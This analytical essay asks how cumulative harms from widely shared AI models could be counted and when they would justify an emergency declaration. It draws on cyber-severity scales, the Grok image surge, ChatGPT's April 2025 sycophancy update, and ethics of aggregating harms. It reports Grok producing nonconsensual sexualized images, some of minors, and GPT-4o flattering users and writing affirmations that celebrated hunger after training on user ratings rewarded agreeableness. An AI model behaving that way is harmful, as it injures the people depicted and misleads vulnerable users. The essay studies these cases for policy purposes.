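Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent nonprofit that began rating cyber events in February 2025, already adds up losses at many organizations. According to IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025), its grid combines the number of organizations that lost £1,000 or more in their UK operations with the total loss. An event reaches Category 5, the top of the scale, when more than 136,000 organizations lose that much and the total exceeds £5 billion. According to CIR Magazine's *CMC launches first ever cyber event severity scale*, the Centre planned to rate only events that might cost more than £100 million, affected several organizations and left enough information to assess.

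In spring 2025, attackers struck two British retailers, Marks & Spencer (M&S) and the Co-op. The Centre rated the attacks as one event because one attacker was probably responsible, both companies disclosed the attacks in late April, and the methods were similar, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event*. The Centre left out an attack on Harrods around the same time, which the same group had claimed, because too little was known about its cause and effects.

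The combined event was a Category 2, with losses of £270 million to £440 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Sets Its Sights on US Expansion* (2026). M&S probably accounted for most of that, as CIR Magazine's *CMC assesses M&S-Co-op attack as Category 2* reports. If the two companies' losses had been assessed separately, the Co-op's might not have appeared on the scale at all. At the low estimate, the Co-op's share would have been below the Centre's £100 million minimum if M&S bore more than about 63% of the loss.

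The other way to build a total is to count the losses that spread from an attack on one company. The August 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused a stoppage that also cost its suppliers and dealers money. NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025) reports that the Centre counted more than 5,000 affected organizations and a loss of about £1.9 billion, which made the attack a Category 3 event (£1 billion to £5 billion).

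On this scale, the faulty update would look large by the number of organizations affected but almost negligible by total loss. This assumes that a pound equals a dollar, that the Centre treats the update as a cyber event, and that it counts refunds. An organization that refunds every customer loses $1,800 a day, so all 500 would pass the £1,000 mark on the first day. Their combined loss would take 112 days to pass £100 million.

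It might never get there, though, because the Centre excludes some losses. Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks* lists the exclusions, which include liability costs, apology payments and impacts on individuals. The Centre leaves these out because the figures are not available soon after an event, and because such payments often move a cost from one party to another without adding to it. That makes sense for measuring damage to the economy, but a mistaken fee is also a transfer. If a customer loses $300 and the bank gains it, the economy as a whole loses nothing, so the customer's loss drops out of the total, as it does under the EU's grouping rules.

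The Centre's ratings also take time. To rate the Jaguar Land Rover incident, four to six people worked full time for over a month, and a committee of five experts then tested their findings in a half-day workshop, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre plans expansion in US* (2026). That process suits a rating published after the event, but waiting for it before acting on the faulty update would add at least $27 million to the losses.

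### Harms with no beginning or end

All of these thresholds depend on an event with a date, such as a storm, a plane crash or a break-in, so that officials can count from that day. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for continuing low-level harms that have no such date, including psychological harm from talking to chatbots, cumulative manipulation and the gradual erosion of reliable information. They distinguish these from what the OECD calls hazards, which are harms that might happen. Standing conditions are already harming people, though nobody can trace the harm to a single incident.

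The shared model's ordinary errors behave in the same way. They cause 1,000 harms a day, and nobody can say when they began. If officials set a limit of 300,000 people harmed a year, the model would exceed it about ten months into every year. If they raised the limit to 400,000 to stop the alarm, the ordinary errors would never trigger it and would go on harming 365,000 people a year.

Gomez and colleagues ran into this difficulty with their own flowchart. When a harm is continuous and worldwide, the answer to its questions about spread and cross-border effects is always yes.

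### Setting a tolerance

Gomez and colleagues propose handling abnormal changes in AI harms the way payment companies handle fraud. These companies expect some fraud every day and don't treat each case as an emergency. They compare losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues list the steps for applying this approach to AI in order.

The parties first have to agree on categories. Developers currently describe overlapping problems in different terms, so nobody can combine or compare their figures. Under the international Basel II rules, monitoring of operational losses became possible only after banks had agreed on types of loss and reported them consistently. Developers would then have to measure continuously, since they now publish only a snapshot from a single study. Only then would it make sense to set tolerances. A reportable event could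 be a spike above the baseline, a sustained increase over a defined window, or a particular harm crossing a fixed level.

If the order is reversed, each developer in effect chooses its own baseline, and nobody examines why the baselines differ. Recorded AI incidents are still too few to support a good baseline, and the large volumes of conversation that could support one belong to private companies. Gomez and colleagues expect that reliable baselines will require sustained data collection and probably pooling across developers. Setting tolerances will therefore take some years, and a response plan written now would need something cruder in the meantime.

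The less data a tolerance is applied to, the looser it has to be. In normal times the example produces 140 reports a week, with a standard deviation of about 12. A tolerance of 10% above the weekly average would be far too tight, giving a false alarm in about one week in nine. Over a quarter (13 weeks), the expected total is 1,820, with a standard deviation of about 43, so chance would almost never push it 10% too high. But a quarter is a long time to leave a fault running, so an office could use a loose weekly tolerance to catch sudden jumps and a tight quarterly one to catch gradual increases.

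### The Bank of England's impact tolerances

Gomez and colleagues also cite the Bank of England, which requires financial firms to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service they provide. The tolerance defines when a disruption becomes intolerable, and it always includes a length of time. A bank might decide that customers could manage without online payments for at most one day. It has to assume the disruption has already happened, then show that it could restore the service within that time in a severe but plausible scenario.

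An impact tolerance has a time limit, unlike the tolerance in the previous proposal, which concerns how much of a harm may continue indefinitely. The time limit is useful when a model is faulty because a bank could commit in advance to a response, such as handing all fee questions to staff if the assistant's error rate stays above a set level for three days.

Impact tolerances would not work here without changes. They usually measure how long a service is unavailable, but the assistant in the example stays available and gives more wrong answers. The bank would never start counting time against the tolerance unless it also measured accuracy. Each bank sets tolerances for its own services, so all 500 organizations could stay within their limits while the total harm quadrupled, as they could under the NIS2 rule.

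Somebody else would have to set a limit for the total. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee has roughly that outlook, since it looks for risks to the financial system as a whole. Oakes, a member of the committee, explains in *Operational resilience in a rapidly changing world* that it worries about anything that impairs key services to households and businesses, such as lending, insurance and payments. But its remit covers only finance, and two-fifths of the harm in the example could be in clinics and schools.

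### Whether a tolerance becomes a permit

The main objection to tolerances is that they make a steady harm officially acceptable. If officials record 1,000 harms a day as normal, they agree that the model may harm 365,000 people a year, at a cost of $109.5 million. A developer that stays below the line can cite it in answer to any complaint, and has little reason to improve the model.

The problem is worse if the baseline rises with the harm. If the tolerance is 10% above the previous year's average and the harm rises by just under 10% each year, the model can go from about 1,000 harms a day to about 2,140 in eight years without ever breaching the tolerance.

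One reply is that refusing to name a number doesn't prevent the harm. The 1,000 daily errors in the example occur either way, and a published figure at least gives critics something specific to dispute. That is true, but it doesn't address the worries about drift and the developer's incentives.

A better answer is to set an absolute ceiling alongside the tolerance. The tolerance catches abnormal changes, and the ceiling applies even when the harm has become normal. With a ceiling of 2,000 harms a day, the slow yearly rise described above would exceed the ceiling in its eighth year, while still within the tolerance.

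The ceiling probably has to apply to both the number of harms and the rate. At current use, a limit of 2,000 harms a day is the same as a limit of 1 in 10,000 outputs. If use quadruples and the rate stays at 1 in 20,000, harms rise to 4,000 a day, which is over the daily limit even though the rate is within its limit. If use falls to 5 million outputs a day and the rate worsens to 1 in 5,000, the model exceeds the rate limit while causing only 1,000 harms a day.

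It is less clear where officials should set the ceiling. They could use the number of mistakes that staff made before their organization adopted the model, but few organizations recorded it. If officials choose a number below the present level, the model is in breach from the first day, which brings back the permanent alarm. They could deal with that by responding differently to breaches of the ceiling and the tolerance. A breach of the tolerance means that something has changed and someone should look for the cause quickly. When a harm has been above the ceiling for years, a deadline for improvement or a fine may suit it better than emergency powers, because the harm isn't sudden. Officials could also lower the ceiling on a published schedule. A ceiling that began at 1,000 harms a day and fell by 5% a year would be about 600 after ten years, and a developer that only kept its error rate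 steady would eventually be in breach.

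## Two real episodes: Grok's sexualized images and ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable users

In the invented example, every harm is a $300 loss and the developer has no reason to keep the faulty update. Neither was true of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which posted millions of sexualized images on his social network X in the winter of 2025–26. An April 2025 update made OpenAI's ChatGPT excessively agreeable for a few days. OpenAI later published figures implying that more than a million people a week show signs of planning suicide in their conversations with ChatGPT, but such figures cannot show how many of them the chatbot harmed. The stress test by Gomez and colleagues escalated both the image abuse and chatbot users' distress, but only after grouping many cases together.

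### Grok on X

Grok has a public account on X. Anyone who sees a photo there can reply asking Grok to alter it and post the result publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. floods X with sexualised photos of women* (Vicens and Satter, 2026) describes a musician in Rio de Janeiro who posted a picture of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat, just before midnight on New Year's Eve. The next day she found notifications from strangers asking Grok to strip her down to a bikini.

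Many of these images gravely harmed the people in them, even though incident rules would rate each one as a separate and fairly mild case. Some showed children, and those were never minor harms, because the law in most countries requires action on even one such image.

The feature went live on December 29, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Two days later Musk shared a picture, made by Grok, of himself in a bikini, and demand rose sharply. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) in *The New York Times*, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

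### Four counts of the images

The best-known figure, 6,700 images an hour, comes from deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. She analyzed the images Grok's account posted over 24 hours and identified those that were sexually suggestive or undressed somebody, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). TechSpot dates her count to January 5–6 and reports that the other leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour combined.

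Other groups used different methods and got different totals.

| Who counted | Period | Method | Sexualized images | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh | January 5–6 | One day of the account's images | About 161,000 | 6,700 |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | AI models classified 525,000 images, with manual checks on some | At least 1.8 million, women only | 8,300 |
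| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | December 29 to January 8 | Random sample of 20,000, scaled up | About 3 million | 11,400 |
| Copyleaks | December 31 | Images in the stream it observed | No total | About 60 |

CCDH, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, got the highest figure partly because it counted men and children as well as women, and treated any picture of someone in underwear or swimwear as sexualized. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the count as 12,995 of the 20,000 images sampled. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, called its figure conservative. The figure covered only images that the company judged nonconsensual, in the part of the stream it could see, on the day the surge began.

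CCDH did not look at the original photos or the requests, so it could not determine consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The 3 million therefore include an unknown number of pictures that people requested of themselves. The AI-written summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) still calls all the images nonconsensual. AI Forensics' policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) provides some evidence that most of them were, since it found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts.

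The estimate for children is less certain than the overall total. CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and age is often hard to judge from a picture.

Secondhand reports also misstated the 6,700 figure. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* gives it as the number for a whole day rather than an hour, which would make the problem 24 times smaller. Gomez and colleagues credit it to AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, and describe it as a peak, though it was an average over one day. An official with a numerical threshold could have made the wrong decision by relying on one of these reports.

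The share of sexualized images seems to have changed much less than their number. For the AI Forensics report *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) sampled 20,000 of Grok's images from December 25 to January 1. People in minimal attire appeared in 53%, and 81% of those people were women, so about 43% of the images showed women in minimal attire. Conger and colleagues' later figure for sexualized images of women was 41%. The comparison is rough because the two used different definitions and the first sample includes the start of the surge, but it suggests that the harm grew mainly because far more people used the tool. If so, a limit on the harmful share alone could have missed the surge.

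X had the full count from the start. Outsiders could count the images posted there because they were public, and Conger and colleagues got their data from a company that collects posts on X. Nobody had to work out which model made the images, because Grok's own account posted them. But no outsider could count the images people made privately in Grok's app and on its website. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), an update from January 20, found that the app and website produced far more explicit images than the account on X did, so every published total leaves out some of the worst material.

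### X's changes and the governments' responses

X at first put the responsibility on users. Its safety account said in early January that anyone who prompted Grok for illegal content would face the same consequences as users who uploaded illegal content themselves, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On January 6, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history without mentioning the images.

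On January 8 X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which cut the number of images sharply. Conger and colleagues counted an average of about 200,000 new sexualized images of women a day before this limit. On January 14 X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. By then AI Forensics had found that fewer than 10% of images showed minimal attire. Grok still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. On January 15, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible.

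Booth's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026) reported on January 19 that Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked the chatbot. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reported that other governments had requested internal data, introduced new rules or threatened to suspend X and Grok. American authorities opened an investigation, but the tool kept running in the United States with limited government intervention, according to Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

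Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, began investigating X in January. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. The investigation covered Grok's answers on X, but gaps in the law meant that Ofcom could not investigate how people made illegal images with the same model in the separate Grok service.

In October 2026, nine months later, Ofcom had gathered its evidence and was deciding whether X had broken the law. If it thinks X did, it must publish a provisional view and let X respond before making a final decision. The investigation had already had some effect. Ofcom found that users whose ages hadn't been verified could sometimes see pornography on X, and X fixed this. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) blocked British users from making or viewing pornographic images in the Grok app.

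Ofcom adds that the company had restricted pictures of real people in revealing clothing on the separate service around the time the investigation opened. But on January 22, Conger and colleagues reported that the app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. The restriction either came slightly later or was narrower than Ofcom's description suggests.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, and that one classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is part of X's service or closely tied to it. The Commission had not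 decided the case when she wrote on December 3, 2026.

A day earlier, an EU ban on AI systems that make nonconsensual intimate images had taken effect. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban could matter because Grok had not stopped making sexualized images. Reuters had found that it still made them even when users said the people depicted had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes further examples, and one of the women depicted sued xAI in January.

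All these measures relied on ordinary powers to block services, regulate platforms and fine companies. None of them was a crisis declaration.

### An update that users liked

The April 2025 fault in ChatGPT was much closer to the invented example, because it began with an update to one model, GPT-4o, and ended when the developer restored the previous version. The update made the model sycophantic: it agreed with users and flattered them even when they were wrong or at risk. In one test, reported in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a person pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

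OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the fault to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so training on their ratings probably made the problem worse.

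Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard behavior tests, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI trusted the users' ratings over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

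This kind of failure is especially hard to catch through feedback because the person it harms may like the answer. A customer who pays the wrong fee has some reason to complain, but someone whose delusion ChatGPT has endorsed may give the reply a thumbs-up. An office that counted complaints could therefore see satisfaction rise along with the harm.

The release ran from Thursday, April 24, to Friday, April 25. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that users soon complained publicly that ChatGPT praised virtually any idea. OpenAI was also monitoring early use, and by Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday, April 29,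 and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

OpenAI could immediately match the complaints to its own release, but outsiders had less information. The company did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes gave too little detail. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release.

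Within two days, the same fault had reached everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put total weekly users at 500 million. The company's later account explained the cause in detail but gave no count of harmful replies or of the people who acted on them.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

Six months later, OpenAI published figures on vulnerable users in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), as shares of weekly ChatGPT users. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* cites 800 million weekly users at that time. Multiplying the shares by that total gives the numbers of people below.

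| Signs in conversations | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some users belong to more than one group, so adding the rows would count them more than once. If the shares are right, the groups contain between 1.2 million and 3 million different people. Gomez and colleagues describe about 500,000 users as showing risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but that figure covers only psychosis and mania. The group with signs of suicidal planning is about twice as large.

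OpenAI warns that its detection system wrongly flags some people. If it wrongly flagged 1 in every 2,000 users who showed no sign of psychosis or mania, 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false positives and only 160,000 would be real cases. OpenAI does not publish this error rate, and it expects the estimates to change as its methods improve.

OpenAI reports on the same page that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's main model, reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80% in such conversations. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about mental health, automated graders judged 92% of the new version's replies acceptable, compared with 27% for the version released in August. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, the large gap between two versions released within months of each other shows that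 the model's response to a person in crisis depends partly on the developer's choices.

### Whether ChatGPT caused the distress

The 1.2 million figure counts people regardless of what caused their suicidal thoughts, and many of them would have had those thoughts without ChatGPT. In US government surveys, about 5% of adults report having seriously considered suicide in the past year. That cannot be compared directly with a weekly share of explicit planning, but it shows that a service with 800 million users will have many users who are already in danger. ChatGPT may have helped some of them. If it made matters worse for 1 in 100 of the 1.2 million, that would be 12,000 people a week, and at 1 in 10 it would be 120,000. OpenAI's data don't show which is closer to the truth.

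Experts quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* warn that chatbots can encourage dependence and reinforce harmful thinking, especially in people with a history of mental illness. Trial results are mixed. In March 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI reported on 981 people who had used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the other way around.

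That same month, researchers at Dartmouth reported a trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had built for therapy. Among people with depression who used it for four weeks, symptoms fell by about half on average, considerably more than among those on a waiting list. But staff monitored the conversations, and ChatGPT's ordinary users have no such supervision.

Neither trial could have revealed much about psychosis. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, a group of 981 people would include, on average, less than one person with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. To detect a 10% rise in a sign that rare, a trial would need more than 2 million people in each of two groups. An outside researcher could not run a trial that large, but OpenAI could, because it already gives new versions to some users before others and could compare the signs of distress in the two groups.

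More recent figures also measure bad replies or reports of harm, not injuries the chatbot caused. Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of bad chatbot replies about suicide and self-harm does not cover what users did next. Booth reports that the AI Incident Database recorded more incidents of harmful interaction between people and computers in 2025, including delusions linked to ChatGPT. Part of the database's overall rise reflects increased press attention.

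Courts must decide cause one person at a time. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in California, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, some over suicides and others over delusions. A court can read every message in a single case, which is far better evidence about that person than any weekly percentage. But even a victory for the family would not show how many others were affected.

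Regulators have mostly asked for information. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, these companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. It is debatable whether the law covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT. If it does, the state will receive a yearly count of ChatGPT's crisis referrals, though a rise could mean either more distress or better detection.

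### CrowdStrike and the speed of recognition

In the CrowdStrike failure, people recognized the single cause within hours. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the company sent a faulty file to Windows computers around the world, which crashed, and many could not restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but by then airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters had lost computers. The next day Microsoft published its estimate of how many computers were affected.

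The same day, British officials met in COBR, which coordinates the government's response to emergencies, and Australia convened its National Coordination Mechanism, which brings agencies and companies together in a crisis.

| Episode | Start | Company's first action | Fuller remedy | First published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | July 19, 2024 | After 78 minutes, withdrew the file | After 6 days, more than 97% of its Windows systems back online | After 1 day |
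| GPT-4o update | April 24, 2025 | After 3 days, changed the instructions | After about 5 days, restored the old version | No count of harms from OpenAI |
| Grok's images | December 29, 2025 | After 10 days, limited them to paying users | After 16 days, announced a ban on revealing edits of real people | After 24 days |
| Distress among ChatGPT users | No clear date | No clear date | GPT-5 update announced in October 2025 | Nearly 3 years after ChatGPT's launch |

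CrowdStrike found its fault quickly but took days to repair the damage, because staff had to fix many of the machines by hand. OpenAI, by contrast, took about three days to recognize that its update was bad and only one more to replace it everywhere. For a fault like OpenAI's, faster detection helps more than faster repair.

Newspapers were describing Grok's sexualized images by January 3, AI Forensics published its first count on January 5, and Oh's hourly figure was public by January 7, so detection was not the main obstacle. Musk had promoted the feature himself, and stopping it meant giving up something many users wanted. A response plan that only improved the counting would have made little difference, because the company already had the numbers and the power to act on them.

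## Whether accumulated harm justifies declaring an emergency

An official could agree that the total harm passes the cumulative threshold for an emergency and still decide against declaring one. In the invented example, the faulty update costs people an extra $900,000 a day, in losses of $300 each. One official could accept that figure but deny that overcharging thousands of people is ever as serious as killing one person. Another could think it is just as serious but see no need for a declaration, because the developer can restore the old version without one.

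### Do small harms add up to a grave one?

Philosophers usually discuss this question using headaches as the example. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that some finite number of mild headaches is worse than one person's early death. A sprained ankle is worse than a headache, but hardly anyone thinks one person's sprain is worse than headaches for billions of people, so enough headaches outweigh a sprain. Enough sprains likewise outweigh a broken ankle, and so on through worse injuries until enough mutilations outweigh a death. If "worse than" is transitive (whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is worse than C), then enough headaches outweigh a death.

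To avoid this conclusion, a critic has to reject a step in the chain or give up transitivity. Norcross finds both implausible. Rejecting the last step, for instance, means accepting that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everyone else in the universe.

He also thinks most people already accept such trades. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would very probably save many American lives each year, and its main drawback would be slower journeys, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose it. Some of the people who die are pedestrians, and others die from the extra pollution, so it isn't enough to reply that drivers accept the danger in return for the convenience. *Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) makes a similar argument using tiny risks. Most people would rather have one person die than have five million people each run a one-in-a-million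 risk of death, which would kill five on average. If they would also rather have all five million run that risk than have them all suffer a day-long headache, they have ranked one death as better than five million headaches.

The best-known case against adding up harms across people comes from Thomas Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other*, in a passage that Bertram (2006) quotes in *Philosophers and the World Cup*. Equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is getting extremely painful shocks. To free him now, rescuers would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If they wait an hour for the match to end, his injury will be no worse, but the shocks will continue. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching, because complaints have to be compared one person at a time and no single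 viewer's complaint comes close to Jones's. Bertram, perhaps half joking, doubts that most people share this conviction.

If we compare individuals' complaints one at a time, it is hard to explain why rescuers should save five people rather than one. In *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, Zhang (2024) argues that Scanlon's solution to this problem fails, and that reasoning from individuals' claims leads us to count how many people are affected in some conflicts but not in others.

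Alex Voorhoeve holds a middle view of this kind. A person's claim to help is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they are. Voorhoeve counts only claims that are strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim, then adds them up. A large number of people who would be bedridden for life can therefore outweigh one person who would die, but no number of people with headaches can. Voorhoeve (2015) applies the idea to public spending on health in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*.

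But this view can produce circular rankings. Enough broken legs may outweigh a death, and enough headaches may outweigh those broken legs, but the death outweighs any number of headaches. An official choosing among all three has no option that beats both of the others. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve's attempt to solve the problems this causes fails.

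### What the three views imply for a shared model

All three views support restoring the old version of the model in the example. Norcross would add up the losses. Scanlon would compare one customer's $300 loss with the burden on any other individual, and an engineer's extra day of work is a smaller burden than losing $300. Voorhoeve would count the customers' claims because no graver claim competes with them.

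Scanlon and Norcross disagree once a response takes something from a person in serious danger. Suppose the emergency office has only one team of investigators, and an attack on a hospital's computers has put a patient's life at risk on the same day. On Scanlon's view, the team should go to the hospital however many customers are overcharged. On Norcross's view, the choice depends on how much the customers lose. If a government will spend up to $10 million on safer roads to prevent one expected death, the update's extra losses are equivalent to one death every 11 days, and the team should go to the banks if helping the hospital would delay that work long enough.

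Under Voorhoeve's view, too, the team should usually go to the hospital, but the customers' circumstances matter. A wrong fee of $300 may cause someone on the edge of eviction to lose their home. If that happened to 1 in 100 of the 3,000 extra victims each day, 30 people a day, or 900 a month, would lose their homes, and their claims might be strong enough to count. The office could not identify these people if it recorded only the size of each loss.

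A plan can avoid most of this dispute by distinguishing between two kinds of burden that a declaration can impose. Accumulated minor harm can justify small, widely spread burdens, such as extra work for developers and deployers. It is a much weaker justification for taking help away from someone in grave danger, which a declaration could do if it led to the model being switched off in clinics.

### Measures that need no declaration

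*Deployment corrections*, a 2023 paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists what a developer can do after releasing a dangerous model: block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, forbid particular uses or shut the model down. The paper is about catastrophic risks, but most of these measures would also work on a faulty update.

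| Measure | Who can take it | Effect in the example | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the old version | Developer | Prevents about 3,000 harms a day | The old version is gone, or the fault is in a shared filter |
| Forbid some uses | Developer or deployer | Staff answer questions about fees | The fault affects many kinds of question |
| Withdraw the model | Developer, or a regulator with power to order it | Prevents all 4,000 harms a day | 500 organizations lose the service |
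| Warn the public | Any authority | Customers check their bills and claim refunds | The errors continue |
| Investigate jointly | Regulators who agree to cooperate | Complaints from five sectors end up in one place | Any regulator can refuse to take part |

O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposals to models that the developer still controls, usually because customers reach the model through the developer's own service. If the developer has published the model's files, anyone may be running a copy, and the developer would have to persuade each deployer to go back to the old version.

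### What it costs to switch off a shared model

Withdrawing the model would prevent $1.2 million of harm a day in the example, including the $300,000 from ordinary errors. It would also take away 20 million answers and decisions that people rely on. The harm prevented comes to 6 cents for each output lost:

$1,200,000 / 20,000,000 = $0.06

If losing an output costs people more than 6 cents on average, the withdrawal does more damage than the fault. The average loss is probably higher than that, since most people would pay more than 6 cents to avoid a few minutes on hold.

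A narrower withdrawal prevents more harm for each output lost. Suppose all 3,000 extra harms come from questions about charges and payments, which make up 2 million outputs a day. Handing only those questions to staff prevents at least $900,000 of harm, or 45 cents for each output lost, assuming the staff do not make the same mistakes. Restoring the old version prevents the same $900,000 without losing any outputs, so withdrawal makes sense only when there is no sound version to restore.

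Averages also hide the people a shutdown would hurt most. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a shutdown could cause deaths or serious economic harm. They suggest that developers agree on fallbacks with customers in advance, such as an older system or human staff, and keep a list of safety-critical customers who retain access when others lose it. If only the 100 clinics in the example kept the faulty model, they would still cause 800 harms a day. Letting them keep it may be right if some patients depend on the clinics' systems, but a clinic that uses the model only to answer questions about opening hours would not qualify as safety-critical.

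Companies also become less willing to withdraw a model as more products depend on it. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta shut down its science model Galactica after three days, before either had many products built on it. If a company withdraws a model that 500 organizations share, customers may leave for a competitor. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that regulators or industry standards may have to counter the resulting pressure to keep the model running.

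### When a declaration adds something

In the simplest version of the example, the developer agrees that the update is faulty, one regulator supervises every deployer, and the old version still works. The developer restores the old version within a day or two, and a declaration would add only publicity. A declaration becomes useful when one of those conditions doesn't hold.

The developer may refuse to act, or may be unable to because it has gone bankrupt or deleted the old version. Refusal alone is not enough to justify emergency powers, since governments dealt with Grok's images by using ordinary powers to block services and investigate companies. The refusal matters if nobody has the legal power to order a rollback, or if using that power takes too long. In the second case, the benefit is easy to estimate:

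Harm prevented by declaring = days saved × extra harm per day

If ordinary orders would take 60 days and an emergency order would take 5, the declaration saves 55 days and prevents $49.5 million of losses. It prevents none of those losses if the developer would have acted within 5 days anyway.

The harm may also fall under several regulators. In the example, each of five regulators sees a fifth of the harm and has no authority over the others. A joint investigation is enough if they all cooperate and the law lets them share complaint files. Otherwise, a declaration helps, provided it puts one agency in charge and lifts the limits on sharing.

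In the third case, everyone agrees that the model must be withdrawn, but doing so would disrupt essential services. Here the declaration is useful mainly for limiting that disruption. A government could extend the deadlines for benefit claims, lend staff to clinics and pay for temporary replacements. It might need to do so even if the developer cooperated fully.

Declaring an emergency still requires the total harm to be large, in addition to one of these conditions. If five regulators cannot agree about a fault that costs $3,000 a day, they have a coordination problem, but it does not justify declaring an emergency.

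### The case against declaring

Emergency law exists for floods, attacks and epidemics, when people would die waiting for a legislature to act. A fault that causes harm over months can also be urgent, even if no single day is dramatic, when ordinary procedure would take longer than the harm can reasonably be allowed to continue. This reasoning does not cover a standing condition. If a model has caused errors at the same rate for five years, the legislature has had time to act, and an official who suddenly declares an emergency is bypassing it.

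A flood is also visible to everyone, whereas accumulated harm is a calculation, and a developer can challenge the reporting rate behind it.

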